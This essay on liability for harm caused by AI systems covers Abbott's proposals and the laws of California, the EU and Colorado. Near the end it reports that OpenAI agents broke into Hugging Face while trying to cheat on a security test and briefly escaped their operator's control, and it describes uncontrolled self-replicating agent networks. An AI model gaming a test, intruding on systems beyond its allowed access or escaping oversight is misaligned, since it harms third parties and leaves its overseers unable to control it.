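Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, objects to holding machines to a stricter standard. Harm by a human worker usually falls under negligence, while the same harm by a computer usually falls under strict product liability. A business choosing between a person and a machine that cost the same would therefore have a reason to choose the person, even if the machine were safer. The machine's manufacturer may pay for accidents, but it can pass that cost on to the business through a higher price.

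Abbott imagines two cars that each travel 10 billion miles. The human driver causes one death every 100 million miles, and the computer driver causes one every billion miles.

| Drivers | Deaths |
|---|---|
| One human and one computer | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| One human and one computer that is ten times safer than before | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| Two of the original computers | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Replacing the human with the computer saves 90 lives, while improving the computer saves nine. Abbott concludes that weakening a manufacturer's incentive to make small safety improvements can be worthwhile if it gets more people to use machines that are already safer than human users.

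Under his proposal, a manufacturer that can show its computer is safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. The court would judge the computer's actions as if a person had taken them, and the manufacturer or retailer would pay any damages. The manufacturer would still have to pay if its car drove at full speed into a lorry that any attentive driver would have seen. But the cyclist in the third case would probably get nothing if a careful human would also have failed to see her.

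Ayres and Balkin, by contrast, look mainly at how people designed, tested and used a system. Abbott's test could make some cases easier for victims to prove. To show that the van drove badly, the cyclist might need only a video and some idea of how a reasonable driver would have reacted, not access to the software or the manufacturer's test results.

Strict liability may discourage safer machines less than Abbott fears. Human drivers must pay only when they were careless. Suppose courts find carelessness in 60 of the 100 deaths that a human driver causes, and damages are the same for each death. The computer that causes 10 deaths leads to at most 10 payments, so it is much cheaper to insure than the human, even though courts judge it more strictly. In general, if a human causes *H* deaths and courts find carelessness in a fraction *f* of them, strict liability puts a safer machine at a disadvantage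 only if the machine causes between *f* × *H* and *H* deaths, which is between 60 and 100 in this example.

Some useful machines may fall within that range, because a company might have to sell a slightly safer car before it can learn to build a much safer one. Abbott's argument is strongest for those machines, but a small safety advantage is hard to show. In 2018, Abbott wrote that computers were already safer drivers than people, noting that Tesla's Autopilot had been involved in one known death in about 130 million miles, but a second death the next day would have made Autopilot's record worse than the human average.

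Abbott's most radical proposal is that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts should compare human drivers with a "reasonable computer" instead of a reasonable person. A driver who hits a child in the dark would then have to pay if a computer would have detected the child, even if no human could have. People could still drive, but at their own financial risk. Abbott notes that the existing standard also doesn't excuse people whose best efforts fall short of reasonable care. But unlike the existing standard, which most people can meet, the new one could eventually be impossible for anyone to meet. Courts would then be making drivers pay for the risks of driving, and a driver's liability would be little evidence that they deserved blame.

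Abbott (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot*, extends the idea into a general principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. This principle can also favour people. The book's description says that businesses sometimes automate to reduce their taxes even when people would serve customers better, and a neutral law would remove that reason to automate.

### California bars one defence

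California has addressed the worry that companies will blame their machines with a law, AB 316, that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, people sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

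Legislators were trying to prevent a problem more than to solve an existing one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of anyone using the defence successfully. Its best example of an attempt came from Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount later. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

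The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. A later analysis by the California Legislature, *AB 316* (2025), reports that amendments made that September clarified which defences remain. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was at fault.

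The forbidden argument may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A company can't argue that the AI did it by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the AI would do, and a skilled lawyer might use much the same evidence for both. The second argument is still more useful to a court because it concerns what the company could have known and done.

The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, AB 316, on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The law doesn't guarantee that the families in such cases will win, and one supporter told the committee that it doesn't make a case any easier to prove. If nobody was careless and no rule of strict liability applies, the victim may still get nothing. For the same reason, the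 law adds little to the cost of a safe machine and shouldn't worry Abbott much.

### Europe presumes a defect

The European Union has done more to help victims prove their cases. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, without proof of carelessness, and explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December), so courts have yet to test it.

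A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale. If the cyclist sued the van's manufacturer under these rules, the case might go as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a witness who saw that the van never slowed down.
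2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the van's logs. It must keep the order proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the van was defective.
4. If it does comply, but the system is so complex that she would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, the court presumes one as long as she shows that a defect is likely.
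5. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the van was not defective.

The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction injured her, or that the van failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. These presumptions are nearly the opposite of the English presumption that computers work, but they apply to compensation claims, not criminal trials. The fourth step gives her only limited help because she still has to show that a defect is likely, which may be difficult if she can't understand the logs or afford an expert.

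The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift the cost to other people. If a safety driver should have braked, the manufacturer still owes the cyclist full compensation, though national law may allow it to recover some of the money from the driver. The manufacturer may owe less if the cyclist was partly at fault.

Abbott's objection remains largely unanswered, since the manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. It has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This brings the standard somewhat closer to negligence, although the defence depends on what science could have revealed rather than on what the manufacturer knew. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The directive doesn't specify whether people are entitled to expect a van to drive as well as a careful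 human or much better, and much of the dispute over standards may depend on how judges decide that.

The directive would not help the rejected accountant, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data.

### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's law does cover hiring. In 2024, the state passed a broader AI act that required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, critics said the act would stifle innovation, and legislators dropped this duty when they replaced the act in 2026. The old act never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) points out. The new one applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays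 it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets courts hold both developers and deployers liable when an automated system materially influences a decision that breaks the state's existing discrimination laws. The court divides fault by how much each contributed. Suppose a screening program rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, and the court awards her $100,000. If it finds the deployer 70% at fault for ignoring complaints and the developer 30% at fault for using biased data, the deployer owes her $70,000 and the developer owes her $30,000.

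If the developer has gone bankrupt, the victim may get only the $70,000. Some American laws avoid this through joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this rule lets a victim collect everything she is owed from any one defendant. Colorado's act permits joint and several liability only where existing law already does.

The act gives no share of the fault to the program, and it doesn't allow courts to assign any to the applicant unless existing law does. This should give victims some protection from jurors who would shift a machine's share of the fault onto them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the program in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. A developer therefore can't escape liability with a warning in the manual if its salespeople promised the opposite. In general, neither the developer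 nor the deployer can use a contract to make the other pay for its own part in the discrimination.

Of the three laws, Colorado's comes closest to Abbott's principle. A company has to obey the same discrimination laws whether it uses a recruiter or a program. The law also meets Ayres and Balkin's demand that people not reduce their duties by replacing a human with a machine. But if a claim requires proof that someone meant to discriminate, the act doesn't require courts to attribute that intention to the program. An applicant could then have a weaker case against a company that used a program than against one whose recruiter revealed that he meant to discriminate.

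The program misread the accountant's experience but didn't discriminate against her, so the rule about fault would not help her, though other parts of the act might. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary, says that a rejected applicant must receive a plain description of the program's role within 30 days. She can also have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Her ten years of experience are a fact, so she could probably get the record corrected. But if the company ignored her, she couldn't sue under these provisions, because only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

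### Systems with no one to sue

These laws all depend on having a person or company to hold liable, and some future AI systems may not have one. Farrar describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held responsible for them. The categories come from medieval English law on animals. A city's chatbot is like a small domestic dog, whose owner pays for the damage it does. Software that prioritises emergency patients is like a dangerous dog, which needs closer control but still has an owner. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed is more like a fox, which has no owner. The worst cases are "wolves", dangerous systems that nobody controls, such as a network of agents that earn money and create further agents.

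Farrar says that one version of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. OpenAI had temporarily lost control of the agents, as an owner does when a dog slips its lead, but everybody knew whose they were, and there was still a company to sue.

It would be harder to find a defendant if an anonymous user had modified a free model and set it running. California's law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, but a victim can't sue someone she can't identify. The European directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it might not reach the original developers either. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees remaining gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of the underlying models' developers.

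The directive does provide a fallback for some commercial products. If a victim can't identify a responsible business in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. Where nobody is liable under the directive, or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may compensate victims of defective products through special schemes, preferably without public money. The victim could then be paid even if nobody had been held responsible for the system.
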